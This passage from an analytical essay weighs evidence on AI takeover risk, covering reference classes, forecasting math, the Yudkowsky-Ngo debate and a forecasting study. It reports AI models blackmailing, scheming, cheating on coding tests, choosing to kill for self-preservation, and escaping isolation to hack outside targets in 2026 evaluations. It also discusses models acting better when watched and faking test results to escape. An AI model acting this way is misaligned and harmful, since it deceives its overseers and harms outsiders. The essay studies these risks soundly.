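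Anyone alive to count the technologies that have killed everyone, or the forecasts of extinction that have come true, must count zero, because either event would have left nobody to record it. The zeros are better evidence about lesser catastrophes, which would have left survivors. They are also relevant to takeover, which people might survive.

A third group of cases compares people with each other. Cleverer people earn somewhat more than average, as Grace noted, but they do not reliably hold power over others. She adds that elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. These cases would matter less if all humans were nearly equal compared with a superintelligence. Grace and Vinding both doubt that they are, because computers could beat novices at chess in the 1950s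 but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Vinding also cites estimates that perfect play would have a rating of only about 3600, which would put the champion closer to perfection than to a beginner. Stockfish's rating has since passed 3600, though such comparisons are rough. Still, the range of human ability in chess seems wide, which makes it more significant that mental ability brings so little power over other people, who can refuse to cooperate.

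Grace tests the argument for AI risk by replacing the word "AI" with "corporation". In her version, corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet people have kept the resulting problems more or less under control. Defenders of the AI argument can reply that corporations consist of people, or are not smart enough to be dangerous. Grace accepts that such replies may be right, but says the argument about AI then has to mention those differences. The comparison is less reassuring about human control than about human survival. Freitas-Groff treated governments and corporations as a reference class and found that they held about 5 to 50 percent of resources, depending on the measure.

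### How much the choice matters

The rule of Laplace's that gave the professional burglar a 91 percent chance can turn any of these counts into a forecast. Suppose that someone lists 100 major technologies and finds that none of them led to a catastrophe. The chance that the next one will is

(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 1/102, or about 1 percent.

Someone else lists ten contests between unequal sides and finds that the stronger side won eight. Its chance of winning the next one is

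(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 9/12, or 75 percent.

These counts are only illustrative. The table sets them beside two periods from Arreguin-Toft's wars.

| Reference class | Count | Forecast by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that led to catastrophe (illustrative) | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| Contests that the stronger side won (illustrative) | 8 of 10 | 75% |
| Unequal wars that the stronger side won, 1800–1849 | 30 of 34 | 86% |
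| Unequal wars that the stronger side won, 1950–1999 | 21 of 43 | 49% |

The 1 percent figure is the chance that a new technology leads to catastrophe at all, while the 75 percent figure is the chance that the stronger side wins once a contest has begun. Both could be right. If there were a 1.3 percent chance of a contest and a 75 percent chance that the AI would win it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 percent.

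The gap between the two figures largely reflects the difference between the claim about motive and the claim about ability. Steam engines and telephones have no aims, so a critic who counts them is including technologies that could not have tried to take over. A defender who counts wars leaves out every case in which nobody attacked. The average of the two figures, 38 percent, has no clear meaning.

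Narrowing a class can also change the result. Freitas-Groff counted only inventions that might have seemed threatening beforehand, and used a version of Laplace's rule that adds a half to the number of catastrophes and one to the number of inventions. His estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0.6 to 6.3 percent. With no catastrophes, this version gives about 0.6 percent after 81 inventions and about 6 percent after seven, so the figure depends almost entirely on how many inventions someone decides were threatening. The starting assumption also matters a good deal, since Laplace's own rule would give 11 percent after seven inventions.

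### The objection that nothing is similar enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases, by deducing it from a theory both trust, or by appealing to personal judgement. They think all three methods fail for extinction caused by AI.

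Narayanan and Kapoor think counting past cases fails because extinction by AI would be "an event like no other". They admit that the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for insurance. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases are much less useful for AI. They say that nobody can learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

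They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Freitas-Groff tried something similar by extrapolating from accidents involving present AI systems, and called the fit tenuous and poor.

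That leaves personal judgement, and even practised forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show whom to trust, because exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell confidently which was better. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. By a rough calculation, if both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with less than a 1 percent chance. Few people have made even a thousand forecasts about such rare events, so the comparison would still be difficult in practice.

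The best answer is to use many imperfect reference classes and see what range they give. Freitas-Groff did this the year before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Depending on how he combined the classes, his estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent. He accepts that two sides can play "reference-class tennis", each arguing from the comparison it prefers, but thinks the exercise shows which comparisons a person needs to reach a high or a low figure. Most of his classes do not support a chance of extinction above one half, but people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried.

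The top of his range for extinction is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which tends to support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about precision. He calls the work rough, and someone who chose different classes could have produced a different range. Even so, neither someone who is 95 percent sure of extinction nor someone who puts the chance at one in a million can claim that history alone justifies their estimate.

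Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that people have to think about many serious risks without a clear reference class. Nuclear escalation is one, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons. She also noted that the site's forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a good forecast, but it was easier to make than one about AI takeover, because the forecasters could follow the build-up of troops and knew of many earlier invasions.

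Hickman also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no reference class for that. Their objection also applies to the critics' favourite comparison, with earlier technologies. If extinction by AI is unlike anything in the past, the harmlessness of those technologies is no reason for confidence.

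### Which cases are similar

Base rates answer part of the charge that the takeover claim is untestable. Premise 2 holds that a far better steerer usually gets its way in a contest, and people can check this wherever they can measure ability separately from the result. In chess, for example, the premise would be false if players with much higher ratings lost half their games. Counts of past results can also contradict a confident expectation, as Arreguin-Toft's count of wars did for anyone who assumed that much larger powers nearly always win.

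But a count tests premise 2 only for the cases in it. A contest with a superintelligence might resemble a novice's game against Stockfish, the hunting of mammoths, or a great power's war against guerrillas. No count can settle which, so the two sides argue about similarity instead of mechanism. That is some progress, because they can argue about particular features, such as what each side starts with, whether the weaker side can understand the threat and respond, and whether the stronger side wants to win. Defenders who rely on the mammoths should explain why people's ability to organise against a threat would not matter, and critics who rely on earlier technologies should explain why machines without aims are a good guide to a machine that might have them.

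## Predictions that could be checked before any takeover

Nobody can run a trial contest between humanity and a superintelligence, but a theory about what AI will do should also have consequences for the weaker systems that already exist. If defenders of the takeover claim state those consequences beforehand, they are making intermediate predictions, which people can check before any takeover. Barnett complained that defenders rarely make any. Some defenders reply that their theories already fit what people see, and others that the worst faults would stay hidden until it was too late.

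### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, held a long written conversation about how hard advanced AI would be to control. Part of it concerned expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. An agent that follows the theory gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. It then chooses the action with the highest total:

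value of an action = sum of (probability × utility) over all its possible outcomes

Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it could solve many unfamiliar problems would come to choose in roughly this way. He feared that such an AI would keep pursuing what it wanted despite any obstacle, including people. Ngo thought real systems might turn out messier than the theory.

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. He argued that people had evolved to survive on the savanna but also went to the Moon, so their ability to plan had carried over to tasks nothing like the ones that produced it. Ngo replied that he was asking specifically for predictions that had come true.

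Yudkowsky said that AI takeover arguments made few predictions that could be checked before any takeover, because common sense had usually made the same predictions first. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities connected with reproduction. A sceptic objects that the theory deserves no credit because everyone already knew people enjoy sex. Yudkowsky thought the sceptic was forgetting that if evolution had not shaped the mind, people might have had a passion for rolling down hills instead.

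Ngo agreed that most of what evolution predicts was already known, but pointed out that biologists have also used it to predict things nobody knew. He argued that a theory that supports such strong claims about future AI should likewise help people understand something they can check today. Yudkowsky answered that it did. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, he will look for another.

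Ngo said it is easy for a theory to fit what people already know. Because scientists have often fallen for an elegant theory and greatly overestimated how well the data supported it, he thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could ever prove a theory as simple as "people want some things more than others" to Ngo, if it were true. He added that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general problem-solvers to learn from. Ngo replied that this made it even more striking that nobody had used the theory to predict something new about either.

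Yudkowsky is right that, in principle, it doesn't matter when an observation was made, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how probable the observation is under each theory. But Ngo is right that people can keep adjusting a theory until it fits. Suppose there are 20 wrong theories, and each has an independent one in ten chance of fitting the known facts by luck. The chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. A theorist who tries all 20 and publishes the one that fits has shown very little. If he had committed to one theory before looking at the facts, a fit would have been much better evidence.

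Yudkowsky himself gives more weight to predictions made in advance. In another conversation, Ngo asked him whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was evidence for a rival view of AI progress. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about it.

Confirming the common-sense predictions also doesn't favour Yudkowsky's account of AI over anyone else's. Almost everyone expects people to look for ways around regulations, for example. Expected utility theory doesn't specify what an agent wants, so even if it described every capable AI perfectly, it would not show that their aims will conflict with human control. An AI that wanted above all to obey its operators would fit the theory as well as one that wanted to replace them.

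Yudkowsky did not claim the certainty of physics. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who still has to work out which way is north but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with one. Yet an estimate he had given earlier that day was very confident for someone that uncertain. He had put the chance that an unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity below 10 percent, partly because he thought people were unprepared to use one.

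A reader of the conversation showed that Ngo's request could be met. Bacteria can often turn chemical A into chemical B and back, but doing both at once wastes energy, so a bacterium should shut down one of the two pathways. More generally, the reader predicted that if cells use their resources efficiently, it should be possible to give every chemical in a cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The reader knew of no experiments on the question, so this was an advance prediction.

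If biologists found a cell that broke the rule by running a wasteful reaction, one reader would first suspect that the reaction had some unknown use. Another reader objected that this made the theory sound unfalsifiable. The first replied that if biologists investigated and found no use, the result would count heavily against expected utility theory. Astronomers had likewise looked for an unknown cause of Uranus's odd orbit before doubting their theory of gravity. A test on bacteria would still provide little evidence about AI, because natural selection has had billions of years to remove waste from cells.

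### Yudkowsky's guesses about the near future

Later in the conversation, Ngo asked about a world in which a century's worth of change had happened within a decade and people had become far richer. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't expect anything close to this, and that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities, so the original prediction and the tentative guess were both wrong. The "would not be the least bit surprised" version cannot turn out wrong, because it describes only Yudkowsky's state of mind.

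He also named a feat that he did not think people could get from an AI without the world ending: making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules. He thought the first system able to do this would be dangerous enough to end the world. If an AI makes two such strawberries and the world does not end, he will have been wrong. The prediction is clear, but people may not be able to test it until very late.

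Nate Soares, who was moderating, tried to identify an earlier test. He thought Yudkowsky was confident that AI would not pass slowly through a half-capable stage between programs that memorise shallow patterns and systems able to take over. Much of Ngo's hope depended on such a stage, since people could use it to learn how to control AI. Yudkowsky would not commit to that prediction, and said he would have no right to "yell at reality" if the stage arrived. But he later said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years with systems that could dramatically increase world output and actually used them for that.

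So far events seem closer to Ngo's picture. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a forum writer known as lc reviewed Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster and observed that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky expected had not come, although AI companies already used their models heavily in AI research. A commenter replied that the jump would not be due yet, because people still have to guide the models closely. Anyone who defends the prediction this way should say how little guidance the models would need before the absence of a jump counted against it.

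### "Until it explodes"

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, put Ngo's complaint more bluntly in the forum thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. He thought it was no coincidence that many standard ideas about AI risk gave no testable predictions until AI had begun its final rapid rise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said he would be happy to bet, but that AI systems and the companies building them have reasons to hide problems. He compared Turner's request to asking for predictions about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, before it collapsed. He expected AI "to look pretty great until it explodes".

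Turner replied that a theory on which anything can happen before the explosion should lose to one that spreads its probability less widely. Suppose that researchers run ten experiments with two possible results each. One theorist gives 80 percent to a particular result every time, and the other always says 50 percent. If the first theorist is right eight times out of ten, the likelihood ratio is

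(0.8^8 × 0.2^2) / 0.5^10 ≈ 6.9

so onlookers should multiply the odds in his favour by about seven. If he is right only five times, the ratio is about nine to one against him. Being specific helps a theorist only if he is mostly right.

But as another participant noticed, Habryka had predicted specifically that AI would look good, not that anything could happen. Turner expected roughly the same. Habryka himself said that if two theories make the same short-term predictions, their success supports both equally, and only later events can distinguish them. He accepted that it would count in Turner's favour if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years. His reasoning about the evidence is correct, but it also means that someone who expects AI to look good until the end can't treat each new case of bad behaviour as a success for his theory.

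Turner denied that the theories agreed in the short run, and listed ideas popular among people worried about AI that he thought had already failed:

- If it is very laborious to specify human goals to a machine, getting GPT-4 to help people should have been extremely hard. It wasn't.
- If it is hard for an AI to reason about itself, "constitutional AI" should have gone badly. In this method, a model judges whether possible training examples fit a written principle, such as "be nice", and then trains on those that do. It worked well.
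- If intelligence comes as a package with the pursuit of goals, researchers should not be able to remove one tendency and leave the rest. But they can reduce a model's flattery, with little apparent loss of ability, by subtracting a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers, from its internal activity.
- If training on varied tasks produces one unified goal, it should be visible inside a trained network. Turner's team examined a network that had learned to solve mazes and found several redundant representations of the square it was heading for, not one simple goal.

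These are the kind of observations Barnett had asked for, and they lower the credibility of anyone who expected the opposite, but it is difficult to find out who did. One participant remembered people in 2019 discussing robots that break vases while cleaning as though this illustrated the central problem. The participant expected that once a robot could clean a room safely, many of the same people would say they had never thought this was the hard part.

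Others quoted older texts to show that some people had said so at the time. In one earlier discussion, a commenter had warned that a method might work for housecleaning robots but stop working somewhere short of superintelligence. MIRI's paper *The Value Learning Problem* says in its abstract that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". GPT-4's helpfulness therefore counts much less against MIRI's paper than against people who thought that machines would struggle to understand instructions. It still counts slightly against the paper because GPT-4 usually acted on the intentions it understood.

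One participant claimed that he would have predicted GPT-4's behaviour correctly in 2019 if someone had described its training to him, but nobody can check that now. His prediction about later systems was more useful. Developers made GPT-4 helpful partly by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they preferred. He expected this method to fail in systems that were opaque, understood their own situation well and acted very independently. He also expected the failures to look clever, unlike those of a stupid machine that follows its orders literally.

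Another participant thought that none of these results should matter. Someone with a good theory of Go who occasionally plays chess should not lose faith in the theory because they predict chess moves badly. Likewise, a theory about superintelligence might not give reliable predictions about GPT-4. On this view, Turner's list does not count against the theory, but, as the participant accepted, correct predictions about today's systems would not support it either. The theory would then rest on its arguments alone, and nothing would show whether they were sound.

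Turner has made predictions that could be proven wrong. Writing as TurnTrout in *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*, he recalled recording a forecast about steering vectors with 60 percent confidence in January 2023, when he had seen the method work on only a few mazes and nobody had tried it on a language model. He also described losing a bet about a research direction after negative results, and making himself admit that another researcher had been more right. A forecaster who says only that things will look fine until they explode has no such chance to find out that he is wrong.

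### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares do point to present systems when they argue that training gives AIs strange motives. In the online material for their book, they offer six observations as signs of "alien drives":

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, schemed, and left messages for itself.
2. Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had built.
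3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
4. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts, and unlike what would happen if it were easy to make AIs nice.

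Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is "distinctly human", since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that AIs rarely behave this way, and that the millions of people who use AI every day in situations unlike its training almost never catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. As an example that is harder to call human, S.K. cites a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and had users post about them online, and some Claude models that showed a similar fascination.

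Whether the drives are alien or human matters less than either side suggests. A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues called the subject a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else. The takeover argument depends on the AI's aims conflicting with human control, and a humanlike love of power would create that conflict, so resemblance to people is only mildly reassuring. The rarity of the behaviour is a better point for the critics, but it is less reassuring because some people expect AIs to behave better when watched.

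The cheating on coding tasks shows how hard it is to score such evidence afterwards. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Theory | Why cheating fits | Why cheating does not fit | Probability a supporter or critic might give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs have alien drives | Training made the model want passed tests, not working programs | An AI hiding its aims would avoid getting caught | 30–80% |
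| AIs have human drives | People cut corners too | Most programmers don't regularly cheat | 30–80% |
| Developers get the motives they train for | Developers rewarded passed tests | Developers wanted working programs | 10–90% |

A supporter of alien drives could give the cheating a probability of 80 percent on his own theory and 10 percent on the theory that developers get what they train for, and so count it as eight-to-one evidence for his side. His opponent could choose 30 percent and 90 percent, and count the same event as three-to-one evidence the other way. Neither would break a rule, because nobody wrote down a probability before the model cheated. To do better, they could each state how often they expect a company's next model to cheat on a fixed set of tasks before it is released.

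A prediction made in advance is still hard to check if its wording is loose. One item on Yudkowsky's 2022 list says that the methods an AI learns for tasks people want done will "readily generalize" to tasks people would rather it could not do. His example is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The writer lc marked this as wrong, because companies spend billions on training models for particular skills, and the models improve at those much faster than at anything else. Habryka disagreed, saying that nobody can push an AI far ahead in one field without improving it in most others, and that software engineering, which models do very well, is one of the skills that worried people most. They agreed about most of the facts, including that more practice on mathematics makes a model better at mathematics. Much of their disagreement was about how much generalisation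 "readily" requires.

A commenter on lc's review found a prediction that would be easier to score. In September 2022 Yudkowsky set up a public betting market on whether, by the end of 2026, people would be able to look inside a language model and find a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to researchers in 2006. The commenter said Yudkowsky's own bets lowered the market's probability to 25 percent. If the answer is yes, someone who said 75 percent earns three times as much credit as someone who said 25 percent. People could still argue about what counts as useful or unfamiliar, and the commenter noted that a person might bet on "no" merely because he expected the patterns to be simple.

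### Two attacks in 2026

More serious evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents in two separate tests attacked real targets outside the tests. An agent here is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps.

In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

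In the other, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

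Several people can claim to have expected something like this. Yudkowsky's example of a person who looks for a way around a regulation fits the agents that got around their isolation. The forum participant's expectation that training from human ratings would fail in independent, self-aware systems also looks more plausible than it did. *The Value Learning Problem* had warned that a system could recognise what people would object to and do it anyway, and Claude Mythos 5 behaved that way.

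But Barnett and colleagues also deserve some credit. In November 2025 they wrote that the most plausible future risks were those already visible in existing systems, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Agents that break into a company to find out how a test is scored are doing something very similar. The attacks fit less well with their broader claim that developers largely get the motives they train for, unless the training rewarded high scores by any means. None of these predictions gave a probability or a date for attacks on outsiders, so it is unclear exactly how much credit each side deserves.

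The attacks are evidence about both AI's ability and its motive, but not equally strong evidence about each. They show that AI agents can break into real computer systems and cooperate in large numbers without permission, which removes some doubt about one possible part of a takeover. They are much weaker evidence that AI could take control of factories or armies, or keep power once people responded.

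The two attacks show that an AI can act against human restrictions without hating anyone or wanting to rule. It may only want to do well at its task. This supports a mild version of premise 3, that an AI's aims will sometimes conflict with human control. But both attacks happened during hacking tests, where the models' assigned work was close to the misconduct, so they don't show that an AI doing other work would try to take over. The replay makes it less likely that Claude Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the target was fictional, though it may not have believed what the researchers told it.

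The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Barnett and colleagues would expect fewer attacks, since they think developers find and correct faults from one version to the next. A pessimist would suspect that the newer models attacked less because they had become better at recognising tests. Both explanations predict fewer attacks, so researchers would learn more from a test that the newer models could not recognise. If the models still attacked less often, the correction was probably real.

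### Whether there is only one critical try

Even perfect records of how weak AI systems behave would be of limited use if strong systems behaved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can test their methods for controlling AI repeatedly, but only before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Once it is that powerful, they argue, the methods must work on the first try, because an AI that tries to kill everyone will succeed.

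Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to switch off, but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend a long time in the same middle range, where people can still correct them. They point out that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing its models, noticing faults and fixing them, without any grand solution.

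Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a similar objection by imagining unfriendly dragons. They argue that it makes little difference whether enslaved dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once grown they will look at each other, nod, and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. Their objection is fair if the dragons are treated as evidence, but it doesn't count against the possibility they illustrate. Microsoft is an imperfect comparison too, because it depends on employees who can refuse orders and on courts that can punish it.

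A commenter on lc's review showed how danger could appear suddenly even if ability grew steadily. In the simplest version,

danger = max(0, x)

where x measures how far an AI's ability exceeds what it would need to defeat human safeguards. If x starts at −50 and rises by one each month, danger stays at zero for 50 months and then begins to climb, although nothing unusual has happened to x. The commenter imagined a series of models that all seem fairly harmless until one, only slightly more capable than the last, fakes its test results and escapes.

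The writer lc was more hopeful about small steps and argued that control methods need only work well enough on each new model for developers to adjust them before the next. The methods that controlled GPT-3 don't have to work on a model many generations later. Another commenter compared this to protecting a house from a thief who keeps getting cleverer. A higher wall helps for a while, but the owner is relying on the thief not to strike before the wall can be improved again.

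There can be one critical try even if AI power grows gradually. If any system ever becomes able to take over, there will be a first one, however slowly AI improves, and nobody will have tested a method of control on such a system before. But if that system differs only slightly from one that people have studied closely, the try requires much less extrapolation. The AI's situation might still change abruptly, because it would have a chance to take over that no earlier system had.

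People can study smaller versions of that change now. An AI in the middle of the range can't seize the world, but it may be able to take money, copy itself or tamper with its own training when it thinks nobody will notice. If AIs passed up such opportunities as they grew more powerful, in tests they could not recognise as tests, the claim that they would seize a larger one should become less credible. The agents in July acted before they were strong enough to win, which is evidence against the idea that every AI with troublesome aims will patiently hide them. That evidence is weaker than it looks because investigators could study only the agents they caught, which would not have included a more patient AI.

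## An experiment in finding evidence both sides would accept

Barnett wanted people who expect disaster to make predictions that others could check, but critics rarely say which results would change their own minds either. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid members of both camps to work out together what evidence would change their minds, a method called adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and Rosenberg (2025) presented them in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

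The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, all 11 sceptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance above 10 percent. It started looking for them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

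Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and every two weeks held a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each summarised the other's view. Their main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the best and spent about an hour on each of four.

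"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. This is narrower than takeover, because AI rule over billions of people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would take over without driving humans extinct.

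The two groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited governments and the public beginning to respond to AI that spring, rather than anything the sceptics had told them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since in a survey at the end each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

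### What a crux is worth

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks a certain event has a 30 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens she will raise her estimate to 27 percent, and if it does not she will lower it to 17 percent. These figures fit together because their average is the estimate she started with:

0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 17% = 20%

If the average came to 23 percent, she would expect the evidence to make her more worried, so she should raise her estimate now instead of waiting. One sceptic in the study noticed this mistake in their own forecast. They had said there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised their estimate must be too low and multiplied it by ten, to 0.00001 percent.

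A crux is valuable if its answer is uncertain and would move the person a long way. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the distance from an old estimate r to a new estimate q on a logarithmic scale:

D(q, r) = q × log(q/r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

The value of the crux in the example is therefore

0.3 × D(27%, 20%) + 0.7 × D(17%, 20%)

They compared this with the value of a crystal ball that would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux in the example is worth about 1.3 percent as much as the crystal ball. The figure is low because the logarithmic scale gives little weight to modest shifts. In plain percentage points, the crux is worth 13 percent as much, since she expects it to move her estimate by 4.2 points on average and the crystal ball to move it by 32.

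On the logarithmic scale, the median concerned participant's own best question was worth about 5 percent of the crystal ball, and the median sceptic's was worth about 10 percent. Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

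Another worthless question was whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals", meaning aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that would help with almost any other aim. Theorists of AI takeover have long predicted such behaviour, but two concerned participants saw problems with the test. One thought a demonstration would be easy to produce, and the other said that everything depended on who judged what counted.

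### The question about dangerous abilities

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (an AI evaluator then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective plans for copying themselves without human help, acquire the resources they needed, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent.

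Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said they would respond to a real demonstration. If METR reached this conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it did not, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 percent, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing.

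The concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would become less worried because evaluators would have caught the danger in time. One sceptic would not have found a "yes" very alarming, since the models might only barely have the abilities, might never use them outside a test, and might frighten people into adopting stronger safeguards.

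With 11 people on each side there were 121 possible pairs of opponents, and for 49 of them this was the question most likely to reduce their disagreement. The pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these estimates:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
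| Chance of catastrophe after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would come closer only after a "no", which both thought more likely. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a single 22.2 percent chance of a "yes", which makes the expected gap

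0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

or about one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5 percent of the gap, because they measured disagreement on their logarithmic scale. So even one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks would leave about 95 percent of this pair's disagreement in place.

An onlooker could learn more from the answer than Blake and Yael expect to. Suppose he starts with even odds on which group understands AI better, and takes the group medians as their predictions, 25 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the other. A "yes" should make him 96 percent confident that the concerned group understands AI better, and a "no" should leave him 43 percent confident. This is the kind of intermediate prediction Barnett asked for, with a date and a probability. It is a modest one, because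 the concerned group also expected a "no" and because the question is mainly about AI's capabilities rather than its goals.

The question is still open. METR's August 2026 account of agents that cooperated without permission and broke into another company's systems is a step towards a "yes", but those acts don't demonstrate all three abilities together. The question's wording may also make it hard to settle in 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum announcement complained that one reading would require a model built for specialised servers to do work that normally takes a team of engineers, a much harder condition than the others.

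A related question may be answered sooner. Participants forecast whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost them at least $10 million, after it sought power in one of several listed ways. Autonomous hacking is on the list, so the attacks in July 2026 appear to meet the power-seeking condition. It remains to be seen whether developers will respond by trying to disable such a system. The median concerned participant had given the whole sequence a 30 percent chance of happening by 2030, and the median sceptic 5 percent.

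### Why the groups stayed apart

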